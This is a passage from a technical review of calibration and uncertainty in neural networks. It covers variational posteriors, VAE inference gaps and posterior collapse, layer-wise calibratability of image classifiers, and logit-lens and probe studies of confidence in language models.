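Two hidden layers remove the theoretical limit. Foong and colleagues prove that some factorised or dropout posterior can then approximate any continuous mean and variance functions of the output arbitrarily closely. For the factorised family, their construction makes the earlier layers almost deterministic. One unit in the last hidden layer computes the desired mean and another computes the desired standard deviation. The second unit is multiplied by a random output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives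 the output the desired spread. The output can therefore have the right variance while the intermediate layers have almost none.

In practice, training did not find such solutions. The factorised and dropout networks were often overconfident between the clusters, with standard deviations ten times too small, and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. Even when Foong and colleagues started from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the bound removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible. The underconfidence at the clusters matches what Odgers and colleagues later proved for linear models.

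These errors affected the results of an active learning test, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. The data described naval propulsion systems with 14 input variables. Each method started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the final prediction error with the error from choosing examples at random. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

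| Method | One hidden layer, active | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, active | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the approximate uncertainties did far worse than random choice. With four, they did about as well as random choice, while exact inference cut the error by a factor of three.

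Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that factorised posteriors become less restrictive with depth. Foong and colleagues point out that Farquhar's group evaluated approximations using classification benchmarks and distances between distributions over weights, so the two groups' results don't directly conflict. A deep factorised network may classify well and still have the wrong uncertainty in a gap in the training data.

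The collapse is more severe in variational message passing, an older method that gives every internal quantity, including the activations, its own distribution. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* that a network's layers are exact equations, such as $z=wx$, and that the method reduces the posterior at such an equation to a single point. Similarly, in the two-variable example, the fitted variance $1-\rho^2$ becomes 0 when the correlation $\rho$ is raised to 1. Methods that sample only the weights avoid this more severe collapse because they compute the activations from the sampled weights.

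Their alternative passes means and variances forwards and backwards through the network without collapsing each quantity's distribution to a point. In their experiments, the weights kept positive variances, and the predictions became less certain where data were sparse. This behaviour is qualitatively right, but it does not show that the variances are the right size.

### Encoders in hierarchical autoencoders

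A variational autoencoder adds another source of error, because its encoder handles each image in a single pass and may not find the best member of the family. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error for an image $x$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{inference gap}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q^*(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\text{amortisation gap}$$

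Here $q^*$ is the best member of the family for that image. The approximation gap comes from the family being too simple, and a richer family can reduce it. The amortisation gap comes from the encoder's failure to find $q^*$, and a larger encoder or a few optimisation steps for each image can reduce it.

Cremer and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the approximation and amortisation gaps on three image datasets. On MNIST, each made up nearly half of the inference gap. The amortisation gap was larger than the approximation gap on Fashion-MNIST and much larger on CIFAR. Increasing the encoder's size mainly reduced the amortisation gap.

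Reducing the inference gap can make latent variables less well calibrated. Suppose the two correlated variables from the start of this section are latent variables. The best factorised posterior, with variances of 0.19, has an approximation gap of 0.83. An encoder that returned the correct variance of 1 for each variable would have an inference gap of 3.43, and the extra 2.60 would count as amortisation error. Removing that error would shrink the variances to 0.19 and make the intervals for each variable too narrow.

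Autoencoders also suffer from posterior collapse. The training bound increases with reconstruction accuracy and decreases with the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. A latent variable whose distribution always equals the prior adds no divergence, so using a variable raises the bound only if the gain in reconstruction exceeds the divergence it adds. *λ-VAE* (2026) notes that collapse can be partial or complete, and that after complete collapse the latent variables carry no information about the image. Its proposed remedy equalises variances, while earlier ones reweight the divergence term.

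Researchers disagree about the cause of posterior collapse. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues review explanations that attribute it to decoders flexible enough to model the data without latent variables, to bad local optima in training, or to latent variables that the data can't identify. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate that collapse begins when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most.

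The linear case shows why such a threshold makes sense. Suppose the data's largest variance in any direction is 4. If the decoder's noise variance is 3, a latent variable can supply the missing 1. If the noise variance is 5, the decoder already predicts too much spread and using a latent variable would only add more, so collapse is the best solution and better optimisation wouldn't prevent it.

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that collapse becomes more likely with each higher layer of a hierarchy, because uncertainty about the lower latent variables carries over to the higher ones. The paper bases this argument on a linear model with an exact posterior and extends it to deep models without measuring them.

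A linear chain of three latent variables illustrates the effect. Let $z_3$, $z_2$ and $z_1$ each have a prior variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent variables, and let $x$ equal $z_1$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The table gives the variance of each latent variable after observing $x$.

| Latent variable | Exact posterior | Best factorised approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$, next to the data | 0.20 | 0.19 |
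| $z_2$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| $z_3$, the top layer | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Even with exact inference, the top variable's posterior stays close to its prior, because little information about $x$ reaches it. The factorised approximation is nearly correct in the layer closest to the data but clearly overconfident in higher layers, where its 90% intervals have about 85% coverage. A collapsed encoder would return 1 for the upper two variables, which would slightly overstate the uncertainty about $z_3$ but be closer to the exact value than the factorised answer.

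When the encoder returns the prior for an upper layer, its error may be large or zero. If the decoder ignores that layer's variable, the exact posterior is the prior, so the encoder's probabilities are correct but carry no information about the input. If the decoder uses the variable, the encoder is discarding information and is too uncertain. The basic rank test of simulation-based calibration can't distinguish these cases, because a method that always returns the prior passes it.

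## When a layer's features do not support the probabilities read from them

An ordinary softmax classifier has fixed weights and deterministic hidden layers, so errors in approximating a posterior over hidden quantities cannot arise. Probabilities read from its layers can still be miscalibrated, because the training loss depends on the output probabilities and does not directly constrain what hidden units represent. Representation mismatch occurs when a readout relies on a structure that the layer lacks, as the logit lens does when an early layer uses different coordinates from the last one. It also occurs when a readout needs information that the layer has discarded. For example, a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may not retain whether a photograph was taken indoors.

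The average logarithmic score separates them. Let $h$ be a layer's features for the input $x$, and let $r(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the readout returns. Because $h$ is computed from $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln r(y\mid h)\big]=\underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{noise in the labels}}+\underbrace{I(Y;X\mid h)}_{\text{discarded information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid h)\,\|\,r(y\mid h)\big]}_{\text{error of the readout}}$$

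The middle term is the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the layer. A new readout can reduce only the last term.

The best possible readout, $p(y\mid h)$, is perfectly calibrated no matter what information the layer has discarded. For example, if 60% of the photographs were taken indoors and the layer kept no information about the setting, this readout would give every photograph a 60% probability of being indoors, which matches the actual frequency. Lost information therefore lowers resolution, but it leads to miscalibration only if the readout cannot express $p(y\mid h)$ or fails to learn it.

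A trained network that has lost some of its layers can give badly calibrated probabilities even though most of the information survives. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) deleted layers from an encoder built to make decisions in a single pass. With eight layers removed, ECE on synthetic test sets was 55.5%, but fitting a single temperature of 0.09 reduced it to 2.5%, below the uncompressed model's 5.9%, because the scores had only become too flat. With twelve layers removed, the decisions themselves had changed, and ECE was still 28.4% after fitting.

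### Calibratability and depth

The best-known study of how this varies with depth is *Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024). Wang and Zhang call one model more calibratable than another if it is better calibrated after both are recalibrated by the same method, which in their study was mostly temperature scaling.

Each layer was tested by freezing a trained image classifier up to that layer, training a linear probe on the layer's features for ten epochs, fitting a temperature to the probe on held-out images, and measuring expected calibration error (ECE) on test images. The test was repeated at many depths in several architectures, for networks trained on CIFAR-100 with weight decay between 0.00005 and 0.0005.

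The probes' accuracy rose with depth, but their ECE was high in the early layers, fell towards the middle, and rose again in the last few. In an 18-layer ResNet, the probe on layer 17 was only 0.14 percentage points more accurate than the one on layer 15, but its ECE was much higher. Networks trained with different weight decay had similar ECE in the middle layers, but near the top, heavier weight decay gave higher ECE. The pattern was milder on CIFAR-10.

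This complicates the earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that networks with less weight decay were worse calibrated. Wang and Zhang found that the raw ECE of an 18-layer ResNet fell and then rose as they increased weight decay. After temperature scaling, ECE only rose. The table gives results after temperature scaling for three ways of training one of their networks on CIFAR-100.

| Training | ECE | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
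|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 2.61% | 0.99 | 73.8% |
| Weight decay 0.0005 | 4.60% | 0.92 | 77.3% |
| Weight decay 0.0005, top layers frozen early | 0.93% | 0.86 | 75.5% |

Heavier weight decay raised ECE but improved cross-entropy, which is a proper score. The second network tested on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. The probabilities were less well calibrated but better overall, because the gain in resolution outweighed the loss in calibration. A less calibratable network is therefore not necessarily less useful.

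The comparison between layers also has a weakness. Wang and Zhang flattened each layer's features into one long vector, so probes at different depths had different numbers of inputs. They also trained the probes on the same images as the network. The top layers of such a network separate its training images almost perfectly, so a probe there has few hard examples to learn from and may become overconfident. Part of the rise at the top could come from reusing these images rather than from anything missing in the features. Training the probes on new images would test this.

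### Why tight clusters hide the hard cases

Wang and Zhang attribute the problem to over-compression. A classifier has to discard details that don't affect the class, but its last layers may also discard the details that make an image a doubtful example of its class. Wang and Zhang estimated compression by the number of bits needed to encode the features to a given precision and by how badly a small decoder reconstructed the image from them. Reconstruction error jumped in the last few layers, where ECE also rose. The jump was larger in networks with heavier weight decay. This correlation doesn't show that over-compression causes the problem, and both estimates of compression are rough.

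A two-class example shows how compression could cause the problem. Half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and the classifier gets 95% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones right. The margin is the gap between the two logits. The temperature in each row minimises cross-entropy.

| Features | Margin, easy and hard | Confidence after scaling, easy and hard | Average gap from accuracy | Cross-entropy |
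|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 3 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Squeezed | 6 and 5 | 0.87 and 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Merged | 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

When training pulls easy and hard inputs towards the centre of the class, their margins become large and similar. The easy inputs then need a temperature of about 2 and the hard ones about 5, so a single temperature fitted to both leaves the easy ones underconfident and the hard ones overconfident. Given enough data, a more flexible recalibrator could still map a margin of 6 to 0.95 and a margin of 5 to 0.73. Once the two kinds of input have merged, no readout can separate them, but ECE is zero again. ECE can therefore fail to detect the worst compression, while cross-entropy rises at every step.

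Wang and Zhang repeated their comparison of training methods with vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each class, and got similar results. But vector scaling is still a linear change to the logits, so these results do not show whether a flexible recalibrator could recover the difference between easy and hard cases.

Papyan and colleagues first described neural collapse, the extreme form of squeezing. *MahaVar* (2026) defines it as the features of each class shrinking towards their mean, so that the covariance within a class approaches zero. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links this shrinkage to the compression of information and proves that the spread within a class on the training set approaches the spread on new inputs as the number of examples per class grows.

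Full collapse is far from universal. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a hard subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training time on two image and two text datasets. Over-compression is probably a bigger problem in long training runs on small datasets, such as Wang and Zhang's 350 epochs on CIFAR, than in general.

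Wang and Zhang also changed how the networks were trained, using the method in the last row of the first table. They divided the layers into groups and froze one group after another, starting from the top, so that the last layers stopped learning early. The U shape disappeared or became much weaker. Compared with ordinary training at the same weight decay, ECE fell from 4.60% to 0.93% and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. In the second network, ECE fell from 4.04% to 1.09%, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points and cross-entropy got slightly worse. The experiment shows that long training of the top layers harms calibratability in these networks, but not that compression is the reason, since freezing changes both the features and the classifier that uses them.

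One experiment suggests that tight feature clusters do not always harm calibration. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. They then froze it and trained a classifier on its features, using one of ten existing training or calibration methods. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell for eight of the ten methods, for example from 5.95% to 5.20% with plain cross-entropy. It rose for the other two, including from 5.49% to 27.02% with mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. The result is hard to interpret because the classifier was also trained separately from the features, which can improve calibration by itself.

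### Training the head separately

Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, trained a wide residual network as usual and froze everything below the head, the part of a classifier that turns features into logits. They then replaced the head with three new layers and trained these on the same images. The table gives ECE on test images. SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits.

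| Dataset | Original network | Temperature scaling | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.88% | 4.40% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.74% | 15.24% | 7.07% |
| SVHN | 3.48% | 1.88% | 0.43% |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The features stayed the same, so they must have contained enough information for the better probabilities, and much of the original miscalibration came from the head. The larger head does not explain the gain, because when Jordahn and Olmos trained a network with the same kind of head from start to finish on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 6.74%.

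They suggest that a head trained jointly with its features can keep moving training examples away from the decision boundary, which raises confidence without improving accuracy. Frozen features prevent this. Another possible explanation is the new head's shorter training, since it reached its best validation loss after an average of 1.2 epochs. The comparison with temperature scaling is also less impressive than it looks, because temperature scaling only reduced the ECE from 21.74% to 15.24% here but removed nearly all of it in Guo and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset.

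Later work supports the view that calibration depends heavily on the head. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) used its calibration method to train either a whole 50-layer ResNet or only the head, with the rest of the network frozen. Training only the head gave calibration errors of 0.58% and 2.49% on two test sets, compared with 0.65% and 2.84% for training the whole network.

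Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained the head and the features together but gave the head a lower learning rate. With a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the lower rate reduced cross-entropy from 2.98 to 1.08 and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%. Temperature scaling of the ordinary network reduced cross-entropy only to 1.78. On CIFAR-10, both methods reached a cross-entropy of 0.38. Slowing the head's learning also changes what the features learn, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from the head or the features.

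Training a new head on frozen features can reduce accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tested a variational version of Jordahn and Olmos's method, in which the new head contains a random hidden layer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.7%, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary network, whereas Jordahn and Olmos had found no loss of accuracy.

Comparing training methods by raw ECE can be misleading. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compared several methods on CIFAR and found ECEs between 2.2% and 6.3%. After temperature scaling, the range was 0.5% to 1.1%, so most of the differences came from the scale of the logits. The paper's method still had about 6% lower cross-entropy than its strongest competitor after scaling. This is better evidence than the differences in raw ECE that training affected the features or their ordering.

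### Recalibrating with several layers

Standard recalibration cannot use information that is lost before the model's output. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, defines recalibration after training as a function from one vector of predicted probabilities to another. Hekler and colleagues found that methods of this kind had little effect on the calibration of one image classifier, the Swin Transformer, on both familiar and shifted images. They suspect that its architecture is the cause, but an experiment on outputs alone can't show whether its hidden layers contain information that would give better probabilities.

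One way to find out is to let the hidden layers vote. Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, froze a network, trained a linear probe after each block of layers, and combined the probes' logits $z^{(k)}$ with the network's own:

$$p(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k z^{(k)}(x)\Big),\qquad \beta_k\ge 0$$

The last term is the network's original output, so setting every other $\beta_k$ to zero gives ordinary temperature scaling. The weights $\beta_k$, at most twenty of them, were fitted on held-out images. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, ECE was 0.060 with temperature scaling and 0.023 with all the layers. Cross-entropy fell from 1.156 to 1.039, and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.5%.

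This shows that it is possible to improve on rescaling the output without changing the network. It is weaker evidence that the hidden layers hold information missing from the last one, because averaging several classifiers often helps by itself. A fair control would combine the same number of separately trained heads on the last layer. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes an ensemble of this kind, with heads that differ in architecture or training data.

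Density-aware calibration uses the hidden layers without asking them to classify. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images and lower the confidence if they are far away. For each chosen layer $l$, $s_l(x)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. A weighted sum of the distances replaces the single temperature:

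$$T(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l(x),\qquad w_l\ge 0$$

The weights were fitted on ordinary held-out images, with no corrupted ones, and temperature scaling was then applied as usual. Like temperature scaling, the weighting leaves the top answers unchanged, so the gains can't come from better accuracy.

Averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption, the method lowered ECE for all twelve combinations of network and dataset, but by very different amounts. ECE fell from 11.54% to 6.49% for one network on CIFAR-100, but only from 8.80% to 8.77% for another. For the six networks reported in detail, ECE changed by less than half a percentage point in either direction on clean images and fell by 0.7 to 8.1 points at the highest level of corruption.

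The fitted weights concentrated on a few layers, and the logit layer was never among the important ones. The logits therefore seem to lack information about unfamiliarity that earlier layers retain. This matters little on familiar images, where a single temperature already calibrates well. Distances can also fail to detect an OOD input, because its features can resemble those of familiar inputs.

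### Telling the two causes apart

In a model with random weights or hidden units, bad probabilities at a layer can come from approximate inference, representation mismatch or both. One can test for inference error by improving the inference on the same trained model, ideally until it matches a trusted reference. Changing only how the probabilities are read from a fixed layer tests for a bad readout. If cross-entropy stays high even with flexible readouts and plenty of labelled data, while readouts from an earlier layer do better, the layer has probably discarded useful information.

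Fixing calibration by changing the readout does not show that the readout was at fault. Suppose a factorised posterior gives half the correct standard deviation. Doubling the width of every interval restores the coverage, even though the inference caused the error. So it makes sense to test the inference first.

The table sorts the main experiments by what they changed.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Can it separate the causes? |
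|---|---|---|---|
| Shekhovtsov and colleagues, moment matching | Network and weights | Inference | Yes, but judged against the model's own probabilities, not outcomes |
| Foong and colleagues, sampling against factorised posteriors | Type of network | Inference | Largely, but for uncertainty at the output |
| Li and colleagues, fine-tuning with sampled units | Architecture | Inference and weights | No |
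| Jordahn and Olmos, new head | Features | Readout | Yes, apart from the short training |
| Khalifa and colleagues, all layers | Network | Readout and the layers it uses | Yes, but not lost information from the benefit of averaging |
| Tomani and colleagues, distances | Network | Readout and the layers it uses | Yes |
| Wang and Zhang, early freezing | Architecture | Features and head | No |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues, slow head | Architecture | Features and head | No |

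Two smaller comparisons come closer to testing both causes in one kind of model. The random layer in Jordahn and Olmos's variational head draws its values from a Gaussian that depends on the image, and the model averages its predictions over the draws. Using ten draws instead of one computes this average more accurately without changing the trained model. On CIFAR-10, this lowered ECE from 2.82% to 1.27% when the random layer had 128 dimensions. With 32 dimensions, ECE rose slightly, from 1.52% to 1.68%. With two dimensions, it rose from 5.83% to 23.12% even though accuracy improved from 34% to 46%, probably because averaging made the predictions underconfident. More accurate computation can therefore reveal miscalibration that sampling noise had hidden. But extra draws only reduce sampling noise and do not correct a Gaussian that is a poor approximation.

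Khalifa and colleagues tested the readout by keeping a network with Monte Carlo dropout, a form of approximate inference, and adding the votes of its hidden layers. On CIFAR-100, with a dropout rate of 0.2, ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.016, while cross-entropy rose slightly from 0.709 to 0.716. The readout therefore caused some of the miscalibration, or could at least compensate for it. The baseline did not use temperature scaling, a simple rescaling that might have reduced ECE as much.

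None of these experiments varies both the inference method and the readout in one trained model. A small Bayesian neural network would be enough to test both. Its posterior could be approximated with a factorised distribution and with a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and each approximation could be used with the original head and with a new head fitted on held-out data. Inference would be the main cause of the miscalibration if Hamiltonian Monte Carlo corrected it under the original head, and the readout would be the cause if only the new head corrected it, with either posterior.

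## How calibration changes from layer to layer in language models

In Wang and Zhang's image classifiers, probes became worse calibrated near the final layers, possibly because of over-compression. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) found the opposite in language models, where overconfidence fell sharply in the last few layers. It measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to every layer. Studies from 2026 used other readouts, and several found that the late layers make calibration worse.

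### Overconfidence that falls in the last layers

Joshi and colleagues tested four open models: phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their main dataset was MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", so the next token should be one of four letters. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the last token and took the most probable of the four letters as the layer's answer and its probability as the layer's confidence.

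Phi-2 has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. On the humanities questions, accuracy stays near the chance level of 25% in the early layers, rises from layer 22 and levels off at layer 26. Expected calibration error (ECE) climbs over layers 25 to 28 and then falls, ending at 0.0345. Over the last few layers, accuracy therefore hardly changes while confidence drops. Joshi and colleagues call this a "confidence correction phase". (Another plot in the paper, for the same model and questions, ends at an ECE of 0.0846, so the exact final value is uncertain.)

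The paper gives more detail for phi-2 on the science and mathematics questions.

| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.4% | 91.7% | 70.3% |
| 22 | 21.5% | 96.3% | 74.8% |
| 24 | 39.8% | 74.4% | 34.6% |
| 26 | 43.6% | 72.5% | 28.9% |
| 28 | 44.2% | 77.2% | 33.0% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 67.6% | 22.4% |
| 31 | 44.6% | 50.4% | 5.9% |

Calibration error rises by only about four points between layers 26 and 28, then falls by 27 points. Joshi and colleagues describe calibration as distributed across the network's depth, but in this case more than half of the improvement happens in the last layer.

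The other three models showed a similar rise and fall in ECE on MMLU. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy levelled off at layer 17, well before ECE peaked, and the final ECE was between 0.016 and 0.028 on the four subject groups. The pattern was much less clear on four smaller datasets, which covered grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions. Accuracy on these datasets kept improving through the layers, so changes in calibration were hard to separate from changes in the answers.

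### Entropy neurons and the calibration direction

A model can lower its confidence without changing its answer. One known mechanism uses entropy neurons, which Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described in 2024. An entropy neuron in the final layer adds to the hidden vector along directions that barely affect the logits directly, because they lie in the effective null space of the output matrix $W_U$. This makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm, the normalisation step before $W_U$, divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

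Suppose the four letters have logits of 3, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the first letter a probability of 71%. If an entropy neuron doubles the number that LayerNorm divides by, the logits become 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 48%. This has the same effect as a temperature of 2, except that the temperature can differ for each input.

Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the null space by deleting the 5%, 10% or 15% of directions that $W_U$ uses least. Accuracy barely changed, and the calibration measures rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. They conclude that the null space plays a supporting role. But deleting a direction from $W_U$ leaves it in the vector that LayerNorm normalizes, so LayerNorm still divides by the same number, and the test would miss most of an entropy neuron's effect. Fixing the neurons' activations at their average values would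 be a better test.

They also looked for a single direction in activation space that controls calibration. If $h_i$ is the vector after layer $i$, their calibration direction is

$$\hat c=\frac13\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{h_i-h_{i-1}}{\lVert h_i-h_{i-1}\rVert}$$

which is the average direction in which phi-2's last three layers move the vector. Adding a small multiple of it, $h_i+\eta\hat c$, lowered ECE and maximum calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on the misconceptions dataset. It was not concentrated in the null space, so it probably works differently from entropy neurons.

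This is limited evidence for a dedicated confidence control. Since $\hat c$ is an average of what the last three layers add, adding it earlier partly imitates those layers and should make the readout more like the final one. Adding almost any vector can also lengthen $h_i$ and flatten the probabilities through LayerNorm, so the experiment needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Similar directions gave no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, so the calibration direction may be peculiar to phi-2.

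### Testing the logit lens

The overconfidence measured before the last layer may be an artifact of the logit lens. Training fits $W_U$ to the last layer's vectors, and the training objective does not score the probabilities that layer 28 gives through the same matrix. A high ECE at layer 28 could therefore mean that the layer lacks information about which answers are doubtful, or only that its vectors differ from the last layer's in scale or coordinates.

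At layers 20 to 22, the lens is almost certainly misleading. It shows phi-2 as 92% to 96% confident even though its accuracy is below chance. If these layers hold no usable information about the answer, a readout fitted to them would give each letter a probability of about 25%, and its ECE would be close to zero.

The smaller peak at layer 28 is harder to judge, because the last three layers could be doing little more than rescaling the logits. If the three losing letters always had equal logits, dividing layer 28's logits by about 2.1 would lower its average confidence from 77% to the final layer's 50%. Finding the same peak in several models does not rule out rescaling, because every model was read with the same kind of lens.

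The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which adds a linear correction at each layer to match the model's final probabilities, could help test whether the plain lens causes the peak in ECE. Researchers could fit the tuned lens on ordinary text, freeze it, run it on MMLU and compare its ECE at each layer with that of the plain lens. If the peak disappeared, that would mean layer 28 already contained the information needed for calibrated probabilities and the plain lens caused the error. If the peak remained, the later layers might be adding information about doubtful answers, or transforming the vector in a way that a linear correction cannot reproduce. Joshi and colleagues used only the plain lens, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

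If the final layer gives the true probabilities for every text, a perfect tuned lens would show no overconfidence at any layer, however the layers work. The best tuned lens at each layer would also be the best possible readout of that layer, and that readout is calibrated whatever information the layer lacks. The tuned lens tests what information a layer holds. Whether layer 28 is "really" overconfident may have no answer, because the model never outputs that layer's probabilities.

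If software stops at an intermediate layer to save computing time and uses the plain output map there, the ECE measured with the logit lens is the calibration error its users get. Fitting a separate temperature for each layer might then be enough to correct it.

### Probes that are best calibrated in the middle

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. The study used five instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and questions from nine datasets on factual recall, logic and mathematics. Kale asked each model for its confidence before and after it answered, and the probe read the vector at the end of that request.

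The table shows the ECE of the probes trained after the answer, averaged over the four models with results at all four layers.

| Questions | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Logic | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Kale concludes that information about correctness is easiest to read around layers 16 to 24 and that calibration often deteriorates in the final layers. But layer 32 is the last layer only in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so the table covers only the first half of that model. Llama-3.1-8B does show the late deterioration. Its ECE rises from 0.09 at layer 16 to 0.18 at layer 32 on factual recall, and from 0.19 to 0.28 on logic.

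Some of this rise may come from the probes. Each had 128 inputs and about a thousand training examples, and Kale did not apply temperature scaling. The probes' ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones declined much less, with average AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower at layer 32 than at layer 16. Calibration also depends heavily on the type of probe. In a separate comparison on factual recall, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised ECE from 0.104 to 0.331.

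Joshi and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Wang and Zhang's because of the architecture, the readout or both. Kale's results point to the readout. Kale's models are transformers, as phi-2 is, but trained probes give a U-shaped curve similar to the one Wang and Zhang found in image classifiers.

Readouts from intermediate layers can help with calibration even when they aren't used as probabilities. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to every layer of three Llama 3 models choosing calls to 50 software tools. They measured how similar each layer's text was to the final output, then trained a classifier on these similarities and the model's own probability to predict whether the call was right. For Llama-3-8B, their best-calibrated version reduced a smoothed form of ECE from 0.184 to 0.036, but recalibrating the model's own probability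 without the layers reduced it to 0.039.

The intermediate layers helped more with deciding when to run a call. A correct call earned 1 point, a skipped call earned 0, and a wrong call lost an amount that depended on the risk. The average score was 0.144 with the best layer-based classifier and 0.118 without the layers. The layers thus improved resolution, the ability to tell correct calls from wrong ones, but had almost no effect on calibration.

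### Confident errors that settle late

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers to which a model assigns a probability of at least 95%. They asked 22,267 factual questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They then applied the logit lens to answers whose final confidence was above 95%.

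The top token settled only in the last 15% of the layers. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two highest logits stayed at or below 0.3 through the first 26 layers, then grew past 4 within three layers. Confident correct answers showed almost the same pattern, so a sudden late rise in confidence cannot be used to identify errors.

This seems to contradict the late fall in confidence that Joshi and colleagues found, but Huang and colleagues selected answers by their final confidence, excluding any that dropped well below 95% at the end. The last layers could lower confidence on average and still raise it for the answers they kept. The tasks also differ, since a factual answer competes with every token in the vocabulary rather than with three other letters.

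Huang and colleagues also compared five base models, which had received only the original training on text, with their instruction-tuned versions. ECE rose in every pair, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, which explains part of the increase in ECE. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

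The chat format accounts for some of this. Huang and colleagues tested three pairs of base and tuned models. On the same plain prompts, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so post-training changed the weights in a way that raises confidence. Adding the chat format multiplied the number of confident errors by another 2 to 6.

One proposed mechanism for the change in the weights is the loss used in direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training. This method trains the model on pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the other. The loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets, so training keeps widening it. In Mistral-7B, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass through the preference data to 0.410 after the tenth and last. Capping the gap limited the final ECE to 0.363, which supports the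 mechanism but leaves most of the miscalibration unexplained.

### Confidence stated in words

A language model can also be asked to write its confidence as a number. This number is generated text and need not equal the probability the model assigns to its answer. For example, a model might assign the letter B a probability of 50% and then write that it is 95% sure.

In Kale's open models, the best probe after the answer had an ECE that was lower than that of the stated confidence by 0.17 on factual recall, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Some of the advantage comes from training the probes on labelled answers. Still, the hidden layers contained information about correctness that the stated numbers did not reflect.

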